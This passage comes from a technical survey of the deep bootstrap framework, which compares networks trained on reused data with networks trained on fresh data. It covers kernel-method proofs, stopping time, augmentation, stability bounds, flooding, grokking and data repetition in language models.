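Suppose, for instance, that each example has 1,000 independent inputs, there are 500 training examples and no noise, and training takes very small steps from zero weights. In the Real World, the weights can only be combinations of the 500 training input vectors. On average, such combinations can recover half of the squared length of the true weight vector, so the test loss never falls below about half its starting value. At the stopping time, when the training loss has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the test loss is about 52% of its starting value in the Real World and about 2% in the Ideal World.

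When no linear function fits the target exactly, the Real World and Ideal World networks can have similar test error, because both stall at the best linear approximation. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed an example of this kind. The bootstrap error therefore depends on how the model relates to the target as well as on the training method. It can also be large when the training set is small.

The gap between the two worlds also depends on the measure. In some image experiments, their test losses diverged while their soft-errors stayed close. The usual classification loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it has no upper limit. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.0001 has a loss of about 9.2 on that example, but its soft-error can't exceed 1. Networks trained on reused data become very confident, even on examples they get wrong,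 as Soudry and colleagues' network did.

Nakkiran's slides also list double descent among the failures. If soft-error rises and falls during training in the Real World but falls steadily in the Ideal World, the two can't match throughout.

Another problem is that the comparison assumes the Real World stops improving at the stopping time. Some networks fit their training set but start to predict well only much later, a behaviour called *grokking*. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) proves that the delay between low training loss and low test loss can be arbitrarily long, even in a network whose features don't change during training. It also shows that, in general, the training curve alone isn't enough to predict whether or when the improvement will come. For a network that improves this late, the Ideal World error at the stopping time would be a poor estimate of the final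 test error.

### A proof for kernel methods

Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021) proved in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods* that the bootstrap error is small for kernel regression with the squared loss, when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and training takes infinitely small steps. Kernel regression approximates a very wide network whose features barely change during training.

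The result depends on the degree of the polynomials the model has learned. When the training time t lies well between d^j and d^(j+1), the Ideal World model is close to the best polynomial approximation of degree j. The Real World model learns the same polynomials in the same order, but if the number of examples n lies well between d^s and d^(s+1), it never gets beyond degree s. Its training error drops to almost zero when t passes n.

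One of their simulations has d = 400 and n = 8,000, which is 400^1.5, so s is 1. The target has a constant, a linear and a quadratic part, which contribute about a quarter, a half and a quarter of its squared size. Leaving out the transitions, the theory predicts these losses as shares of the starting loss:

| Training time | Real World training loss | Real World test loss | Ideal World test loss |
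|---|---|---|---|
| Between 400 and 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Between 8,000 and 160,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beyond 160,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The middle row shows the phenomenon that Nakkiran and colleagues described. The Real World model fits its training set exactly, including the quadratic part, but its predictions on new inputs are still almost the same as those of the Ideal World model, which has fitted only the constant and linear parts. The Real World model must fit the rest of its training targets in a way that hardly affects its other predictions, much as in benign overfitting. The Ideal World model predicts better only once it has seen enough data to learn the quadratic part.

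All three stages were visible in the simulations, although the transitions were gradual because 400 dimensions are too few for sharp steps. The stages also appeared when Ghosh and colleagues used ordinary SGD to train two-layer networks with 400,000 hidden units and fixed random first-layer weights.

The theorem also explains the linear regression counterexample. The middle stage disappears when n is close to a whole power of d. The counterexample has 500 examples in 1,000 dimensions, so n is close to the first power of d. The Ideal World model then learns the next part of the target at about the time the Real World model runs out of data.

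Ghosh and colleagues show that speed on fresh data doesn't always determine test error. They compared an ordinary kernel with a cyclic kernel, designed for targets that stay the same when the input coordinates are shifted in a cycle. On such a target, both kernels learn at the same rate in the Ideal World. In the Real World, the cyclic kernel behaves as if it had d times as many examples, where d is the number of coordinates, so it takes longer to fit the training set and ends with a lower test error. The full formula accounts for this through the stopping time, but the simpler claim that good online learners generalise well does not.

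*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) studies a solvable model of networks whose features change during training. In this model, feature learning can speed up progress on fresh data, but after long training on a fixed dataset, test loss falls with the number of examples at the same rate as without it. If training on reused data matches training on fresh data in this model, the network that learns features must also fit its training set sooner, which cancels its advantage.

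Ghosh and colleagues say that their setting is far from practice. Real data have low-dimensional structure instead of filling a sphere, and real networks learn features. In classification, a network may also keep improving after it has labelled every training example correctly. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) solves a related random-feature model and shows how the gap between training and test loss grows gradually as training reuses the same examples.

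### Later tests

In *Similarity and Generalization*, Fonseca and Guidetti (2022) tested the framework on a task other than classification by training networks to decide whether two handwritten digits were the same. The Real World networks trained on 12,000 pairs for 40 epochs, and the Ideal World networks trained on 480,000 pairs once. In every scenario with label noise, the two no longer performed alike. When 10% of the pairs had the wrong label, the Real World networks did clearly worse, and the fully connected networks fell behind sooner than the convolutional ones.

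This limits where the framework applies, since real labels always contain some mistakes. But Fonseca and Guidetti plotted test error, which, by Nakkiran and Bansal's result, should differ between the worlds when labels are noisy. These plots don't show whether soft-error would have matched.

The evidence from generative models is mixed. *Generative Modeling with Continuous Flows* (2026) compared training one such model on a stored dataset with training it on fresh samples. After 4,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.008 with the stored dataset and 2.984 with fresh samples, a difference smaller than the standard errors of about 0.04 over five runs. The paper doesn't continue training to the point where the stored dataset might run out.

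For language models, several groups have measured what repeated text is worth. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training for several epochs helps, with diminishing returns. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) sets out their formula, in which U words of text repeated R times after the first pass are worth

U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

words of fresh text, where R* is a constant fitted to experiments. If R* is 15, four passes are worth about 3.7 passes of fresh text, which is close to a match. A hundred passes are worth only 16.

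Later experiments were less favourable to reuse. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that formulas of this kind predict too low a loss when data is repeated many times, and that the error grows as the model gets larger relative to the amount of unique text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss starts to rise if a model sees the same text too often, whereas the formula predicts that it levels off. But *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when a language model learns from long worked solutions, extra passes over a smaller set can do better than spending the same computation on more examples, which would make the bootstrap error negative.

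Most of these studies measure loss, which also diverged between training on reused and fresh data in the image experiments, so they don't refute the claim about soft-error. They do show that repeating text a few times is nearly harmless but repeating it many times is not. For language models, nobody seems to have compared soft-errors up to a stopping time, as Nakkiran and colleagues did for images.

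### Two unexplained quantities instead of one

One objection is that the framework replaces the unexplained generalisation gap with two unexplained quantities, the speed of learning on fresh data and the stopping time. The small bootstrap error also needs explaining, because outside kernel methods the evidence for it is experimental. Nakkiran accepts much of this. In his slides, he lists open problems of learning from fresh data, including why some architectures learn some kinds of data faster and why pretraining speeds up learning, and adds that "essentially all mysteries in ML remain".

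The exchange still helps, because a network in the Ideal World can't lower its error by memorising, which removes the hardest part of the old problem. Error in the Ideal World also matters by itself, because the largest models are already trained in conditions close to it. They seldom repeat their training set, as *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) notes. If the two worlds match, this also explains why the same architectures work well with 50,000 images and with a billion, which would otherwise be a coincidence.

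The framework is less useful for predicting test error than for explaining it, because measuring the Ideal World curve requires data that the Real World lacks. Anyone who had 5 million labelled pictures would train on them. Synthetic data make the comparison feasible.

A deeper difficulty is that fast learning on fresh data may itself depend on simplicity bias. In Ghosh and colleagues' theorem, models in both worlds learn low-degree polynomials first, and the final Real World error is the part of the target above degree s, plus any noise. The model therefore predicts well only if a simple function captures most of the target. The split explains why reusing data adds so little error, but the error is low to begin with because of simplicity.

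For deep networks on photographs, the same division of labour is plausible but unproven. The framework changes when in training a preference for simplicity is needed. In the usual account, training must prefer a simple function among the many that fit the training set. If the Real World network stays close to the Ideal World one until it has fitted its examples, it doesn't need that preference at the end of training. A network learning from endless photographs need only learn, within the same number of steps, the patterns that matter for new ones.

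## Why a slower fit to the training set can lower test error

In Nakkiran and colleagues' framework, a network's final test error depends on how fast it would learn from fresh data and on when it finishes fitting its training set. The Real World network, which reuses a fixed training set, follows the test error curve of the Ideal World network, which sees fresh data at every step, until its training error reaches about 1%. It then nearly stops improving. Fitting the training set more slowly should therefore lower test error, because the Real World network follows the falling curve for longer. The framework does not imply that slower training always generalises better, because slowing the fit does not improve the Ideal World network.

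Sedghi and Nakkiran's rule is therefore to choose methods that learn quickly in the Ideal World but don't fit too quickly in the Real World. They think pretraining, convolutions and skip connections help mainly by speeding up learning in the Ideal World, while regularisation and data augmentation help mainly by slowing the fit in the Real World.

### Two networks on one curve

Suppose two networks train on 50,000 images in batches of 128, or about 390 steps per epoch. They have the same Ideal World curve, on which soft-error is 20% after 7,800 steps and halves each time the number of steps quadruples. Network A fits its training set at epoch 20 (7,800 steps) and network B at epoch 80 (31,200 steps). If the bootstrap error is zero, test soft-error at those points is 20% for A and 10% for B.

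| Epoch | Steps | Ideal World | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,900 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 20 | 7,800 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40 | 15,600 | 14% | 20% | 14% |
| 80 | 31,200 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 160 | 62,400 | 7% | 20% | 10% |

Training A for more epochs doesn't help, because it has already fitted its data. If the labels were random, B would gain nothing either, because the Ideal World curve would be flat.

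Network A stops improving because it has almost no training error left to learn from. With the usual classification loss, the size of an example's gradient is roughly proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives its label. Once the training soft-error is 1%, the gradients are on average about a twentieth as large as those fresh examples would produce in a network with a soft-error of 20%.

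Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, argue that gradient descent generalises when the gradients of many examples point in the same direction. As training goes on, the examples that the network has already fitted contribute little to the gradient, so a few unusual ones dominate the updates, and these later updates help generalisation less.

A linear model with six inputs and four training examples illustrates the principle. Each training example has one input of its own, and all four share a sixth. The shared input's weight receives four times the average gradient of each training example's private weight, so gradient descent from zero ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared input and 0.2 on each of those private inputs. On a fifth example, which has the shared input and a new private one, the model predicts −0.8 where the target is −1. Without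 the shared input, the model would fit the four training examples just as well but predict 0 on the fifth.

### Why a lower learning rate is no remedy

Lowering the learning rate delays the fit, but it slows the Ideal World network too. When steps are very small, cutting the rate to a quarter means both networks need four times as many steps to reach the same point. Network A would then reach its stopping time at epoch 80, but the Ideal World curve would also be stretched fourfold, so it would still be at 20%.

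Nakkiran and colleagues found this kind of mirroring in their experiments. They trained a range of architectures with initial learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the two worlds ended with similar soft-errors at every rate. In another run they divided the rate by ten at one third and again at two thirds of the way through training, and the error dropped at the same points in both worlds. Learning rates affect test error in practice because real steps are not very small, but in these experiments the effect also appeared in the Ideal World, where there is no training set to fit.

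### More data and data augmentation

The clearest evidence for the stopping-time argument comes from changing the size of the training set. Adding examples can't change the Ideal World curve, because the Ideal World network never repeats an example, so it can only postpone the stopping time or shrink the bootstrap error. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-5m training sets of different sizes and found both effects, with the later stopping time having the larger effect. Each run stayed fairly close to the Ideal World curve until its training error fell below 1%, after which its test soft-error barely changed. With small training sets, the two worlds could differ noticeably.

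Data augmentation is a less clean test because it can change both curves. In the Ideal World, augmentation alters each fresh picture once. Random cropping and flipping barely changed the ResNet-18's Ideal World curve, but they delayed the fit in the Real World because the network was rarely trained on exactly the same picture twice. Augmentation usually reduced the bootstrap error as well, so the delay doesn't explain the whole benefit.

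The same cropping and flipping clearly hurt AlexNet and a fully connected network in the Ideal World. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is because these two networks, unlike the ResNet, don't average their features over all positions in the picture, so shifting a picture affects them more. Augmentation can therefore harm such networks as well as help them. If it raised network B's soft-error at step 31,200 from 10% to 25%, B would do worse than A despite stopping later. Sedghi and Nakkiran report that some aggressive augmentations, such as blending two pictures or blanking out part of one, can also harm Ideal World learning, though the benefit of slower fitting outweighs the harm.

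### "Train faster, generalize better"

An earlier and well-known theory gives what sounds like the opposite advice. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, used uniform stability, which limits how much the loss on any input can change when one training example is swapped. They proved that the expected generalisation gap, measured in loss, is at most this amount. For a convex loss, which has no local minima apart from the best ones, and small enough steps, they showed that

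gap ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of all the step sizes),

where L is the largest gradient that any example can produce and n is the number of training examples.

The proof runs SGD twice from the same starting weights, on two training sets that differ in one example. At each step, SGD picks the differing example with probability 1/n, and the two sets of weights then move apart by at most 2L times the step size, where L limits how fast the loss can change. At all other steps both runs use the same example, and with a convex loss this cannot push the weights further apart. Adding up the expected increases in distance and multiplying by L gives the bound.

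Neural networks don't have convex losses, so a shared example can also push the two runs apart. Hardt and colleagues rely on the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it first uses the differing example. If the step size at step t is at most c/t, the bound grows like T^(1 − 1/(βc+1))/n, where T is the number of steps and β measures how quickly the gradient changes. If βc is 1, taking four times as many steps doubles the bound.

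These bounds are lower for network A, which fits in fewer steps, and Hardt and colleagues recommend designing architectures that train fast. But the bounds limit the gap between training and test loss, not the test loss. Chatterjee and Zielinski note that a network that has taken no steps has no gap, and on ten balanced classes such a network gets about 90% of pictures wrong.

For a network that fits its training set, the generalisation gap and the test error are nearly the same, so the two pieces of advice can conflict. Both favour more data and a network that learns quickly from fresh examples, but they differ on data augmentation. Augmentation adds training steps, which raises the bound, yet it often lowers test error. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an upper bound can rise while the gap falls. The bound is also too loose to settle the matter, as the random-label experiment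 showed for uniform stability. Nakkiran and colleagues add that stability bounds can't be tight for the bootstrap error, which can be small when the generalisation gap is large.

Dropout and weight decay should help under both theories, but for different reasons. Hardt and colleagues show that dropout lowers the effective Lipschitz constant L and weight decay lowers the effective smoothness constant β, whereas Sedghi and Nakkiran argue that regularisation helps by delaying the fit to the training set.

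### Holding the training loss above zero

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, tried to stop the loss from vanishing. Their method, *flooding*, replaces the training loss J with

|J − b| + b,

where b is a small positive number called the flood level. Above b nothing changes. Below b the gradient reverses, so training pushes the loss back up. With b = 0.05, a batch with a loss of 0.03 counts as 0.07. The loss then hovers around b instead of falling to zero.

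They trained for 500 epochs and chose b between 0 and 0.10 using held-out images. These are some of the test accuracies, in percent.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | With flooding |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.45 | 98.76 |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 92.38 | 92.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | 75.38 | 75.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 with augmentation and a falling learning rate | 88.05 | 89.61 |
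| CIFAR-100, ResNet-44 | 46.00 | 45.83 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-44 with augmentation and a falling learning rate | 63.38 | 63.70 |

The gains are small, and the CIFAR networks trained without augmentation didn't improve at all. On small synthetic datasets with 10% of the labels flipped, flooding added about 5 to 7 points, but only 1 to 4 when training was stopped at the best epoch both with and without flooding.

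Flooding probably doesn't slow the fit in the sense of the stopping-time argument. The best flood level often left the training error at zero, and the method does little until the loss is already low, so it should hardly change the stopping time. Where flooding helps, the network must improve after it has fitted its data. Ishida and colleagues expect that hovering at a fixed loss lets the weights drift into flat regions, and they show that the loss around the final weights was flatter. Their theorem doesn't settle this, because it concerns how well the flooded loss estimates the true loss of a fixed function, not which function training finds.

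### When test error changes after the fit

The argument also assumes that test error falls steadily until the stopping time and then stays constant. Both assumptions may fail when labels are noisy. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* and *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* both trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. In such runs the test error can fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called *epoch-wise double descent*. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), only networks wide enough to interpolate showed the second fall within 4,000 epochs. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) explains the pattern as a combination of several U-shaped error curves with their lowest points at different times, and finds it in underparameterised models too. If the test error is rising, delaying the stopping time doesn't help, and it's better to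 stop at the lowest point.

Grokking, in which a network generalises long after it fits its training data, is a more extreme exception. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. The numbers were abstract symbols, so the network had to learn the pattern from the equations alone. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but there was little sign of generalisation before step 100,000, and accuracy on the other half of the table took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. On a related task, when the training set was 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the amount of data needed compared with most other changes.

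The stopping-time argument fails here both at the stopping time and afterwards. The whole table has only 9,312 equations, so an Ideal World network would soon have seen all of them and could memorise them. At the stopping time it would probably have a much lower test error than the Real World network, whose test error is still close to that of guessing. Much later the Real World network catches up, although its training error has hardly changed.

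Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, trace the delay in grokking to a switch from one implicit bias early in training to another late in training. They study homogeneous networks whose starting weights are multiplied by a large factor α and that train with a small weight decay λ. While the weights are large, tiny changes in their direction are enough to fit the data, so the network's features stay almost fixed and it behaves like a support vector machine built on those features. Weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to e^(−λt), so after a time of about ln(α)/λ the features have to change. Training then moves relatively quickly to a KKT point of the network's own margin problem. With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, the switch comes at a time of about 4,600, and halving λ doubles the wait.

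In one example, a network starts with the classifier that has the largest margin relative to the length of the weight vector, and ends with the one that has the largest margin relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values. It was trained on 256 examples with 100,000 inputs each, of which only three mattered. Leaving out constants, the first classifier needs on the order of 300,000 examples to generalise on this task, and the second only about 100. The network fitted its training set early, and its test accuracy later jumped to 100%.

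The late switch can also raise test error. When they drew the data so that the first kind of classifier was the right one, the network's test accuracy reached 100% early and then fell to nearly 50%, which they call *misgrokking*. So the move to a new margin problem helps only if the way that margin measures the weights suits the data.

Grokking seems to need unusual conditions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, text and molecules and removed it from arithmetic tasks. They attribute it to the length of the weight vector. Lyu and colleagues object that length alone can't explain it, because a homogeneous network can represent the same classifier at any length. They also found that larger starting weights or weaker weight decay lengthened the delay before test error fell on modular addition. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) works out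 when grokking appears in a simpler statistical model, and finds that with weak regularisation the delay can grow without limit as the dataset grows. Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error stayed essentially flat after image classifiers trained with standard settings had fit their training data.

### Reusing text in language models

Language models seldom fit their training text completely, so the practical question is how many times a model can reread the same text before it does worse than one that reads new text. Muennighoff and colleagues gave an early answer in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) four times had a loss 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. They note that this agrees with the deep bootstrap framework. Some of their models got worse with many passes.

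Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost of repetition directly. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each with a model of the same size that read the same amount of fresh text. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, was about

0.02 × z^1.07, where z = (extra epochs) / (unique tokens per parameter).

With four epochs and 20 unique tokens per parameter, z is 0.15 and the extra loss is about 0.003. With 2 unique tokens per parameter, the extra loss is about 0.03. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated text fell to half that of fresh text after four or five epochs when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when they trained on 300 tokens per parameter. Some heavily repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single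 epoch on the same text, which Muennighoff and colleagues' formula can't represent.

With a corpus fixed at a billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The stopping-time argument would predict this decrease, since a larger model can fit the same text sooner. When the amount of unique text grew with the model, the best number of epochs hardly changed. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, overfit repeated text more than ordinary models do.

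The order and frequency of repeats also matter. Chai and Xiong found that rereading one chunk of text many times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, with the same number of epochs. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated text at 10% of training and varied how often each piece appeared. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, possibly because a few repeats are almost as good as fresh text, while a tiny set repeated very often is soon memorised and stops affecting the weights.

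Altering the text on each pass serves the same purpose as augmenting images. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports results for models trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text for 32 epochs, with and without replacing some tokens with random ones. With replacement, the 134-million-parameter model reached its lowest validation loss at epoch 8.0 instead of 5.3, and that loss was 4.84 instead of 4.97. For the 336-million-parameter model, the minimum stayed at epoch 4.7 and was only 0.06 lower. Validation loss later rose in both models, but it rose less with replacement. These results come from single runs.

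Diffusion language models learn to restore text that has been partly hidden or corrupted, so each time a passage is repeated they train on a different version of it. According to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), they resist overfitting to repeated text markedly better than ordinary language models, which predict the next token. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), a diffusion model with a billion parameters was trained on the same billion tokens 480 times, and its scores on tests of common sense and general knowledge had still not levelled off. Diffusion models eventually overfit too, later with more unique text and earlier with more parameters, but their test scores usually start to fall much later than their validation loss starts to rise.
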